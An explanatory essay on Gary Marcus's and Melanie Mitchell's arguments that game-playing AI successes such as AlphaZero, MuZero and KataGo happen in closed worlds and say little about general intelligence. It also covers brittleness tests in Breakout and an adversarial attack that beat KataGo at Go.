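# Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell on games as closed worlds

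## What makes a game a closed world

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence and sold it to Uber in 2016. He has argued for years that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, will not produce general intelligence on its own. Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. In a 2019 book for general readers and a 2021 paper, she examined why people in AI keep expecting human-level machines too soon.

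Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell both argue that when a program beats the best humans at chess, Go or a video game, this is weaker evidence of progress towards general intelligence than it seems. Neither doubts the victories, and Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called the strongest Go programs "a marvel of AI engineering". They object that a game is a closed world, meaning that somebody has fixed and fully specified its possible states, legal actions and goal in advance. Most of life is an open world, where new kinds of object, event and goal can appear that nobody listed beforehand.

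How much this matters depends on how the programs learn.

### A robot dog and 78 numbers

Many of the famous game-playing programs use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The program acts, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices, without being shown the right answers. In *Rewards for Robots*, a chapter of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell (2019) explains the method with an imaginary robot dog, Rosie, that has to learn to walk up to a ball and kick it.

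Rosie's sensors measure only the number of steps to the ball, from 0 to 25. The dog can only step forward, step back or kick. The program keeps a table with one number for each of the 78 combinations of 26 distances and three actions. Each number starts at zero and is the program's current estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from taking that action at that distance.

In the first episode the dog acts at random. After some hundreds of useless moves it happens to kick while standing at the ball, and receives a reward of 10. The program writes 10 in the cell for "zero steps away, kick", and that is all it learns from the episode. In the second episode the dog happens to move from one step away to zero steps away. Because the table already holds a 10 there, the program gives that forward step a fraction of the value; Mitchell uses 8. Later episodes assign values in the same way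 to forward steps farther from the ball. If the fraction stays at four-fifths, stepping forward from distance *d* ends up worth 10 × 0.8^*d*, which is 6.4 at two steps and about 0.04 at twenty-five. Even 0.04 is more than the value of stepping back, so the dog walks the right way. Mitchell simulated this and found that Rosie needed about 300 episodes to perform perfectly from any starting distance.

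A car learning to drive in a crowded city has too many possible states to list in a table. Its state is everything its cameras and other sensors register at a given moment, and even a camera with only 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can produce 2^10,000 different images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Repeated episodes are also a problem. Carrying Rosie and the ball back into position hundreds of times would only be tedious, but a car that learned this way would have to crash hundreds of times before it learned to avoid crashing.

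To address these problems, engineers replace the table with a neural network and the street with a simulation, where crashes do no harm. The network takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for every action. If training goes well, it gives similar values for similar states and sensible values for states that did not come up in training. Using a neural network this way is called deep reinforcement learning.

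The second remedy depends on how accurate the simulation is, and a computer can simulate a chessboard exactly but can only approximate a street. Robots have learned to walk, hop and grasp objects in simulators and then done so in the real world, with varying success, but Mitchell notes that these skills transfer less well as the environment gets more complex and less predictable. She thinks it makes sense, then, that the greatest successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 had come in domains that a computer can simulate perfectly, above all in games.

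### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Programs for board games usually also use tree search. The program simulates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, and picks the move that leads to the best outcomes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM in the 1950s, looked four or five turns ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that counted things like pieces and kings. It also improved by playing against itself (self-play). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked in much the same way, with a deeper search, specialised hardware and a lot of chess knowledge that its engineers put in by hand. Machine learning was not central to it.

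DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, built an Atari player that used no tree search. A network took in the last four screen frames and estimated the value of each joystick action, with the game's points as the reward. DeepMind demonstrated it on seven games in 2013 and later on 49. On more than half of the 49, it outscored a professional games tester who had practised each game for two hours. DeepMind trained the network afresh for every game, so nothing it learned in one helped it in the next. Mitchell quotes Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, describing the appeal of video games, which he said are like microcosms of the real world but "cleaner and more constrained".

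AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, combined search with learning. Deep Blue's approach had not worked for Go because the game offers too many moves and nobody had found a formula for working out from the board who was winning. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search instead. The program samples continuations, partly at random, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and then samples more often from the moves that have done well. A neural network guides the choice of which moves to try first.

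The first AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used none. It began with random moves, played about five million games against itself, and used the results of each search to correct the network that had guided the search. (Mitchell describes the search as playing lines out to the end, but this version used the network's estimate of the winner instead.) It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Two months later, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

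Self-play suits this kind of learning because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that when a program discovers a small trick, its copy immediately uses the trick against it. Self-play also supplies as many training games as researchers want to run. But the copies need an environment to play in, and Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, pointed out in the same article that all of these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

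### The properties inside the word

"Closed" covers several properties, and a game can have some without the others. Chess has all of them. Its rules are fixed and complete, so they determine the result of every move. Each position has a finite list of legal moves. Both players have perfect information, meaning they can see the whole state of the game at all times. The score is unambiguous; AlphaZero's was plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly, which follows from the first two properties because chess consists entirely of its rules and moves.

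The rules also stay the same over time, so what a program has learned never goes out of date. This property is easy to overlook because the rules of board games rarely change. Marcus tests it with a thought experiment that also appears in *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. AlphaGo trained on a 19-by-19 board. Marcus says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25* that moving it to an 18-by-18 board would mean retraining it on millions of new games.

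Marcus wrote in 2018 that AlphaZero's success suggests its methods may well reach superhuman level on "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games". In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A deterministic game has no element of chance, such as dice, and a discrete game is played in separate moves. He added that the same methods might not be enough even for some other games.

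A closed world can still be large and difficult. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves on an average turn, and a Go player among about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go has about 10^170 possible boards, which, according to the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*, is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

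So Go, like the city street, has no table like Rosie's. A neural network got around that problem in Go, and could in principle do so on the street. But a program can also practise Go five million times in games identical to the real thing, which it can't do with driving on the street. Of Mitchell's two obstacles, the lack of a simulator is the one that separates open worlds from closed ones.

### Cases in between

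Few activities outside board games have all six properties or none of them.

| | Fixed rules | Finite list of moves | Perfect information | Unambiguous score | Perfect simulator | Rules stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Poker | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| StarCraft II | yes | yes, but vast | no | yes | yes | between updates |
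| *Jeopardy!* | yes | no | no | yes | no | format only |
| Charades | loosely | no | no | mostly | no | mostly |
| Protein folding | roughly known | no | yes | yes | approximate | yes |
| Driving | partly | no | no | no | no | no |

Poker differs from chess in only one column, because players cannot see each other's cards. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played poker against four professionals for 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead. StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the parts of the map where they have soldiers or buildings, took AI a little longer. In 2018, Quanta Magazine reported that no AI could yet beat top players at it. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* recounts that reinforcement learning has since mastered both StarCraft II and the team battle game Dota 2.

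This weakens one part of Marcus's case. In 2018 he argued that perfect information makes chess and Go especially amenable to brute force and big data. He knew about poker, and replied that DeepStack, another successful poker program, had needed different built-in structures from AlphaZero's. That may be so, but it concerns how many designs are needed. Hidden information alone turned out not to be much of a barrier as long as programs still had the rules, the score and a simulator.

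*Jeopardy!* is an awkward case for the definition. The American quiz show has a fixed format and keeps score in dollars, but its clues can be about anything and an answer can be anything one can say in English. No simulator can produce endless new clues the way a chess program produces new positions. Even so, IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis group *Jeopardy!* with chess and Go among the successes they call "astonishing but basically frivolous". A detail from their book helps explain the grouping. According to getAbstract's review, Watson looked to Wikipedia for 95% of its answers. If one encyclopedia contains nearly every answer, the quiz is much more closed than it looks.

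Marcus uses charades to dispute the idea that Go is among the most challenging of domains. Charades has hardly any rules, and children play it. But a player may make any gesture, and a good gesture is one that a particular person will understand, so practising requires something that stands in for a human guesser. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) used the same example and asked of Go, "Challenging for whom?" She judged that the skills charades requires, including acting and working out what other people are thinking, were far beyond any AI at the time.

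Protein folding is difficult for a different reason, the lack of a perfect simulator. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the task is to work out the shape from the chain. Chemists know the rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, and since 2008 people have played an online game, Foldit, that scores the structures they build. In 2018 protein folding looked like a candidate for AlphaZero's method of learning by self-play. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein structures with great accuracy, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured, not by self-play. A large stock of solved examples can evidently make up for the lack of a perfect simulator if right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart.

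Driving has almost none of the features on the list. Other people break the highway code. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a bird that flies straight at the car's camera, the sort of event a simulator's designers don't think to include. Marcus and Davis add that a car trained in one city may do badly in another. Driving is also hard to score, because a car should deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life when things go wrong, and there is no agreed way to combine these goals into one number.

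An objective that is easy to measure can also be the wrong one. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay was built to engage people, and according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, it learned in 2016 that racist insults did this best. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. AI can still handle some open-world tasks. Driverless taxis, for example, now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Their makers had no perfect simulator and have logged many miles on real roads.

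### Where the phrase comes from

Neither Marcus's 2018 paper nor Mitchell's 2021 paper contains the words "closed world". The nearest phrase in Marcus's own writing is in *Rebooting AI*, where he and Davis call for "a general form of intelligence rather than brute force tailored to closed systems", as quoted in New York Journal of Books' *Rebooting AI* review. The reviewer explains that a machine can forecast every possible move in Go because the board and the rules are fixed. They are fixed, but a machine cannot forecast every move because there are 10^170 possible boards. The publisher's blurb, on Penguin Random House's *Rebooting AI* page, places AI's achievements so far in "closed systems with fixed sets of rules" and contrasts these with an open-ended real world. Commentators were using the exact wording by 2021, when Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World*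 included "closed-world games" in its subtitle.

The phrase "closed world" has an older, unrelated use in database logic. Someone who makes the "closed-world assumption" draws conclusions from incomplete records by treating a statement as false if the database neither contains nor implies it. For example, if a timetable lists no 9:15 train, they conclude that there isn't one. The assumption is about how complete the records are, so people can make it about a railway or a hospital, even though neither is a closed world in the sense used for games.

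Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue and later endorsed *Rebooting AI*, uses nearly the same vocabulary as Marcus and Davis. In the interview clip *Garry Kasparov: Open-Ended AI*, he says chess, Go and Dota are closed systems because "we humans fill the machine with a target, with rules". He says that what a machine learns in a closed system does not automatically transfer to an open-ended one.

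## Marcus on what AlphaZero was given in advance

DeepMind presented its Go and chess programs as evidence that a machine can start from nothing. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman "starting tabula rasa", or as a blank slate, knowing only the basic rules of Go. In December they made the same claim for AlphaZero at chess and shogi. Marcus replied in January 2018 that the programs were not blank slates, and that what DeepMind had supplied beforehand explained much of their success.

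His paper refers to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together as "AlphaStar", which is confusing because DeepMind gave that name to its StarCraft II program a year later. The paper does not discuss that program.

### Four variables

Marcus starts from a formula:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for the algorithms an agent has before it learns anything, *r* for the formats in which it can represent things, *k* for the knowledge it starts with, and *e* for its experience. The first three make up its innate machinery. Marcus uses "innate" to mean acquired independently of learning, which covers what biology supplies in an animal and what programmers wrote or chose before training began in a program.

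This formula is a way to ask where a system's abilities came from. Nobody can calculate anything with it, since *k* has no unit. A blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to zero, perhaps a single operation that adjusts a network in response to rewards, and everything else would come from *e*.

No program is literally a "tabula rasa." The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing one means assuming something about the problems it will face. Marcus cites a similar result for *r*. The useful question is therefore how much DeepMind built into AlphaZero.

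### What the programmers supplied

The most important item is tree search. DeepMind's programmers wrote the procedure for simulating moves and replies; AlphaGo Zero did not discover it. Silver and colleagues reported that the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it picked moves without searching and 5,185 when it searched. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four. Search also contributed to the lower rating, because the network had learned by imitating the moves that the search chose.

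Another is convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every point on the board, so the network can recognize a shape in any corner after learning it in one. DeepMind also supplied the grid of the board and the complete rules, which the search used to work out the position after each imagined move. Marcus puts the board and the rules under *r*, though the rules would fit just as well under *k*. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind also turned every training position into eight equivalent ones.

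Chess needed different representations. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how AlphaZero's network encodes a move. For each of the 64 squares, there are 73 ways of moving a piece from it: 56 along the lines a queen can travel, eight knight's jumps, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. This gives 4,672 possible moves. Because the encoding includes the knight's jumps, the network doesn't have to learn that some pieces jump. But this particular structure made little difference. When DeepMind used a plain list of moves instead, AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly and ended up almost equally strong.

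DeepMind disclosed all of this. Both papers list the domain knowledge the programs used, including the rules and the grid, but they leave out tree search, which DeepMind regarded as a general-purpose method and not as knowledge about Go. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "tabula rasa" means. The description is accurate if the term means "without human strategy", but Marcus is right to reject it if the term means "without built-in structure".

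### The Atari comparison

To argue that the built-in structure made a difference, Marcus compares the board-game programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which was much closer to a blank slate. The Atari player had no rules, no tree search, no tricks for exploiting symmetry, and no representation of any particular game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick actions. Marcus infers that it would have failed at Go, and that AlphaGo's success must therefore come partly from its built-in structure.

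Marcus did not test this inference. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari player on Go, seen it fail and not reported it, but his only reason was that the experiment would have been so easy. There is more evidence for the inference than for the suspicion. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wrote in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that learners of the Atari player's type were still far behind the best programs at chess and Go.

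Marcus concludes that AlphaGo illustrates the opposite of blank-slate learning, "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". His negative argument is that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed, and that its programs would probably do worse if it removed the rest. He calls these observations indisputable. His positive argument is that the right built-in knowledge improved the results. He considers this argument weaker because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many tasks. A slip in one sentence obscures which argument he considers weaker, but his next paragraph makes it clear.

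### Taking the rules away

The prediction in the second half of the negative argument has not held up well. By the time Marcus wrote, DeepMind had already removed one item, the symmetry tricks. AlphaZero did not use them in Go or chess, and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. The comparison is uneven, because AlphaZero had played 21 million training games and its opponent 4.9 million. In the terms of the formula, DeepMind may have replaced some *k* with more *e*.

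AlphaZero plans with a simulator that returns the exact board after each imagined move. Its successor, MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, isn't given the rules and has to learn a substitute for the simulator. One part of its network converts the current board, or the last few seconds of an Atari game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an imagined move and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. A third part estimates which moves look promising and who is likely to win. The tree search runs entirely on these hidden states. Training adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions match the search's choices, the points and the final results, but it doesn't require a hidden state to resemble a real position.

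MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record for average score across 57 Atari games. This counts against another of Marcus's guesses, that a system that could play both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs had. MuZero had tree search, which the Atari player lacked, but it was not given the rules of the games, which AlphaZero needed.

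Much was still built into MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the tree search, the convolutional layers and the encoding of the board as a grid. They also gave MuZero the list of legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it imagined. During practice games, software enforced the real rules and reported who had won. MuZero had to learn the rules, but it did so inside a perfect copy of the game and during a million training steps, whereas a person can learn the rules of a new board game in a few minutes from someone's explanation.

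Giving MuZero more time to search kept improving its Go, but its Atari scores rose only slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its learned model was less accurate for Atari. They hope such methods will work where no perfect simulator exists, but I expect a street to be harder to model than an Atari game, so the Atari result gives some reason to doubt that they will.

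### One network for many boards

Marcus's point that a Go program would need retraining for a different board size fairly described the programs of the time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero's method were limited to one board size and one set of rules. But Wu's program, KataGo, uses a single network for boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and for several variants of the rules. An extra input marks which points are on the board, and some layers summarise the whole board and adjust for its width.

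So the limitation came from how people had designed the programs, not from self-play itself. However, KataGo had practised on smaller boards because Wu had anticipated that board sizes would vary, so its example doesn't show that a program could cope with a change its designer hadn't thought of. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero's method general because it worked for three games, but points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

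KataGo also provides a rough measure of how much built-in knowledge helps. Wu gave it some facts about Go, such as whether a "ladder" (a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board) would capture a group of stones. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late in its training. Without these Go-specific inputs and two small optimisations, KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. These additions made training meaningfully faster, but more computing power can achieve the same result.

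Even tree search may be less essential during play than AlphaGo Zero's ratings suggest. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the network of the Go program KataGo is competitive with top professionals without any search. The network still needed search to get that good, because it learned from the search's choices.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the history of game programs. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while, until general methods that can use more computing power overtake those programs. Hand-coded understanding lost to massive search in chess and to search combined with self-play in Go, and Sutton tells similar stories about speech recognition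 and computer vision. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, he thinks researchers should favor search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more of it.

Marcus and Sutton can both cite AlphaZero in support of their views. Marcus counts its tree search as innate structure that programmers had to provide, while Sutton sees search as the kind of general method that makes built-in knowledge of Go unnecessary. AlphaZero was given a lot of search and very little Go strategy, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

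They disagree more sharply about concepts such as objects and space. Marcus had included both in a list of ten things he thought important to build in, alongside causality, sets, paths and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. Sutton says programmers should not build in space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the world is too complicated for our simple ideas about them. He wants programs to discover such things for themselves.

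Marcus had presented his list on 5 October 2017, in a debate at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Facebook. The announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, from NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, summarised LeCun's view as being that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed him on the list, LeCun said none of its ten items needed to be innate.

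Marcus found this odd coming from LeCun, whose best-known work is on convolution. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears, which is one of the ten items. In 1989 LeCun had written that generalisation improves with more built-in knowledge. Sutton similarly allows that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. LeCun and Sutton both accept some built-in structure, and the argument is over how much. Marcus complained that AI researchers rarely discussed this, but in February 2018 LeCun debated it again at Stanford, this time with Christopher Manning, a specialist in language processing. Stanford AI Lab's *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018) records the topic as which innate assumptions to build into deep learning systems.

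Another reply to Marcus is that evolution is a slower form of learning, so even innate knowledge ultimately comes from experience. He calls this one of the weakest rejoinders he has heard. If "learning" covers every change over time, he says, then rock formations are a product of learning too. Evolution produces creatures that start life with knowledge, so it is not an alternative to innate knowledge.

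I think he is right about the word, but the reply contains a better argument than the one he answers. If evolution, which had no programmer, could produce an innate grasp of objects, then a long enough training process might also produce one without anyone writing it by hand. Marcus objects that each AI system would have to repeat a large part of a billion years of evolution. That objection is about efficiency, and it weakens as computing gets cheaper or if one system can pass on what it has learned to the next.

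### Two theses that can come apart

Marcus's paper argues that games are unrepresentative of the problems an intelligent system has to solve, and that AI needs more innate machinery. A person can accept either claim without accepting the other.

Marcus points out that Go is difficult in only some ways. It requires pattern recognition and search. In the strategy game Civilization, players plan transport networks and weigh farming against weapons, with incomplete information. In Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers, they form alliances and guess one another's intentions. Charades requires acting and language. Marcus thinks each type of task may need its own built-in tools, so success at Go, chess and shogi supports conclusions about other games of the same type, but is weaker evidence about tasks that differ more from them.

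He complains that DeepMind's conclusions about AlphaGo Zero included no such limit. They did not, but the paper's methods section says the approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". It adds that very similar algorithms had worked well in video games, robotics and industrial control.

The MuZero project shows how someone can accept the first thesis without the second. Because real-world problems rarely come with a perfect simulator, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program less to start with and had it learn more.

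The first thesis also weakens part of Marcus's argument for the second. If we can learn little about other problems from success at Go, then the usefulness of tree search in Go is weak evidence that other problems need built-in structure. Marcus partly concedes this when he says that nobody knows how general his positive argument is.

His evidence from biology does not have this weakness. Infants seem to track objects and reason about them early in life, and some animals can walk within moments of birth. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which is better off with some innate knowledge than having to learn from life-threatening mistakes. Innate knowledge is most useful where practice is dangerous or expensive. Practice at Go takes only computing time, so Go is one of the places where we should expect innate knowledge to matter least. MuZero's success without the rules is therefore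 weak evidence about what a household robot needs. But the ibex example doesn't show that programmers must supply the knowledge, because a robot might gain it from earlier training on something safer.

### The 2019 forecast

By the following year Marcus was relying mainly on the first thesis. In *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an August essay for Wired, Marcus (2019) asked whether DeepMind, which had lost $572 million in 2018, was on the right track scientifically. He thought it had relied too heavily on a single technique, deep reinforcement learning.

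His main complaint was that the results depended on narrow conditions. Small changes to the Atari game Breakout could ruin a program's play. DeepMind's StarCraft program had beaten humans on one map with one of the game's three playable species, or "races", and did worse on other maps and with other races. The StarCraft example was soon out of date, because that October DeepMind published a version that reached the game's Grandmaster rank with all three races. However, DeepMind had trained a separate network for each race, which fits Marcus's remark that switching characters meant retraining.

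Marcus called deep reinforcement learning "a kind of turbocharged memorization". This is misleading about Go programs, because almost every long game reaches positions that nobody has played before, and the programs handle them well. A fairer criticism is that their skill doesn't extend to new conditions. Marcus concluded that people could rely on the technique only in well-controlled environments with few surprises. Go is such an environment, since by his account neither the board nor the rules have changed in 2,000 years.

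Marcus ended the essay by guessing that within ten years people would look back on deep reinforcement learning as overrated, and would see that researchers had neglected other important approaches, including the study of how children learn. He guessed that the technique would become a useful and widespread tool but would not change the world. The ten years end in August 2029, but he did not say who would judge the forecast or how they would measure "overrated".

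## Mitchell on transfer, brittleness and the step from narrow to general ability

Marcus focuses on what DeepMind's programmers built into their programs, while Mitchell is more concerned with what people conclude when such a program wins. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell blames four fallacies for the overconfident forecasts that AI researchers have made since the 1950s. Three of them bear on games, though the paper spends only a few sentences on games. She makes the case more fully in chapters 8 to 10 of her 2019 book.

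### Three fallacies

The first fallacy is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any advance on a narrow task is also an advance towards general AI. Mitchell gives examples. New Scientist recalled in 2016 that people had hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution". IBM called Watson a first step into "cognitive systems", and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was described as a "step toward general intelligence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

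The monkey does get higher with every tree, but height is the wrong measure of its progress, and on this argument a Go rating is the wrong measure of progress towards general ability. Dreyfus and Mitchell both think the obstacle has always been common sense, which a program doesn't need, however strong it becomes at Go. Mitchell uses the term to mean broad knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations and predict what will happen.

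The second fallacy is to assume that whatever people find hard is also hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of evolutionary experience, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. We don't notice how much the older part does because it works without effort.

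If Moravec is right, Go takes people years to master partly because evolution never prepared them for it, so their difficulty with Go is a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer. That is why Mitchell agrees with Marcus that charades is harder than Go for a machine. She considers complex mathematical problems, like Go, hard for people and relatively easy for machines.

The third fallacy is loose wording. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the programs did what the names described. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still believe it understood something. Mitchell's modern example comes from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and said of one match that only near the end "AlphaGo thought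 it would win". AlphaGo computed an estimate of its chance of winning, and Silver could have said that this estimate stayed low until late in the game.

Mitchell accepts that Silver knows this. She worries that the shorthand misleads the public and shapes how experts think. "Learn" is her most important case, because we expect a person who has learned something to be able to use it elsewhere, and game programs usually can't.

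### Separate networks and a dishwasher

The chapter "Beyond Games" in Mitchell's book is mainly about transfer, which means using what was learned in one task to do better at another. According to SuperSummary's study guide *Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell points out that AlphaGo and AlphaZero used a separate network for each game and that DeepMind trained each one from scratch. She calls a program that plays Go better than anyone but can do nothing else the "ultimate idiot savant". People, by contrast, carry motor skills and strategic habits from one activity to the next.

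She also doubts that the Atari games were as demanding as they looked. Researchers at Uber AI Labs found that simple random search, or a genetic algorithm (which keeps and mutates the best of many random candidates), could rival DeepMind's method on several of the games.

Mitchell contrasts Rosie, a robot dog whose situation could be described with one number, with a robot that loads a dishwasher. The dish-loading robot would have to deal with plates of any shape, some of them hidden behind others, and with glasses that break. It isn't obvious what reward it should get, since a full dishwasher may still be badly loaded. Mitchell concludes that deep reinforcement learning has been shown to work in principle, but that using it for tasks like this will take significant breakthroughs.

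### Brittleness, and the paddle that moved

Mitchell defines brittleness as unpredictable errors in situations that differ from the training data. Her best explanation is shortcut learning, in which a system picks up statistical associations in its training data that produce correct answers, sometimes for the wrong reasons. When those associations no longer hold, the system makes errors. She adds that researchers still don't fully understand what causes brittleness, so this explanation isn't established.

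Mitchell's standard example from games is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Her slides for the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning* show the ordinary game next to a version with the paddle slightly higher up. Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious reported this test in *Schema Networks* (2017). They tested A3C rather than DeepMind's original Atari player. A3C is a later DeepMind method in which several copies of a program play at once and pool their experience in one network.

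Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on 200,000 frames of the standard game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 20. When they also gave it labels for the objects on the screen, the average rose to 11.1. Their own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4. It learns local rules of cause and effect between objects and plans backwards from the reward, so raising the paddle changes its plan but not the rules. The result was similar with a wall across the middle of the screen, where A3C scored about 9 points and the Schema Network about 35.

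The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on the standard game, so readers cannot work out how far it fell when the paddle was moved. The training was also short compared with the 50 million frames of each game on which DeepMind's original Atari player trained. They say that people have no trouble with such changes, which is surely true, but they give no human scores.

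The obvious fix is to train on varied versions of the game, which Kansky and colleagues tested only indirectly. In another experiment, six colours of brick earned a point and two lost one, and the colours appeared in random places throughout training. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good side and averaged −3.8 points, or 1.6 with object labels, against 5.8 for the Schema Network. So training on varied brick layouts did not teach A3C which colours to aim for. But they never trained it with the paddle at different heights, and KataGo's success on many board sizes suggests that this might well have worked, at least for changes the designers had foreseen.

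*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes a more recent test that changes the rules themselves. An adversary takes legal actions away from self-play programs in small poker games and several other settings. In one family of poker games, it did 2.2 times as much harm as removing actions at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not restore the programs' play. These results are only partly evidence of brittleness, because a perfect player would also do worse without its best options.

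### How an amateur beat KataGo

In Breakout, the experimenters altered the game. KataGo lost to an amateur under the ordinary rules.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues first hand-built a position that KataGo badly misjudged. They then trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to let KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports wins even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so more search is not a reliable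 cure.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Gleave's co-authors, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 games out of 15. In early 2023, Marcus wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied on massive data "without true depth". He took the result as a reminder that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to novel circumstances.

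In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives an explanation that fits Mitchell's account of shortcuts. Wu says that rules of thumb for judging a group's survival work for ordinary groups but fail for ring-shaped ones. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges rings. Beginners can misjudge them too, but a person usually grasps the idea after a few examples.

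KataGo is still a strong player despite the defeat. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), that head start gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the opening of the deciding game, but few people had expected him to win the match. The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses, an advantage that no human opponent gets.

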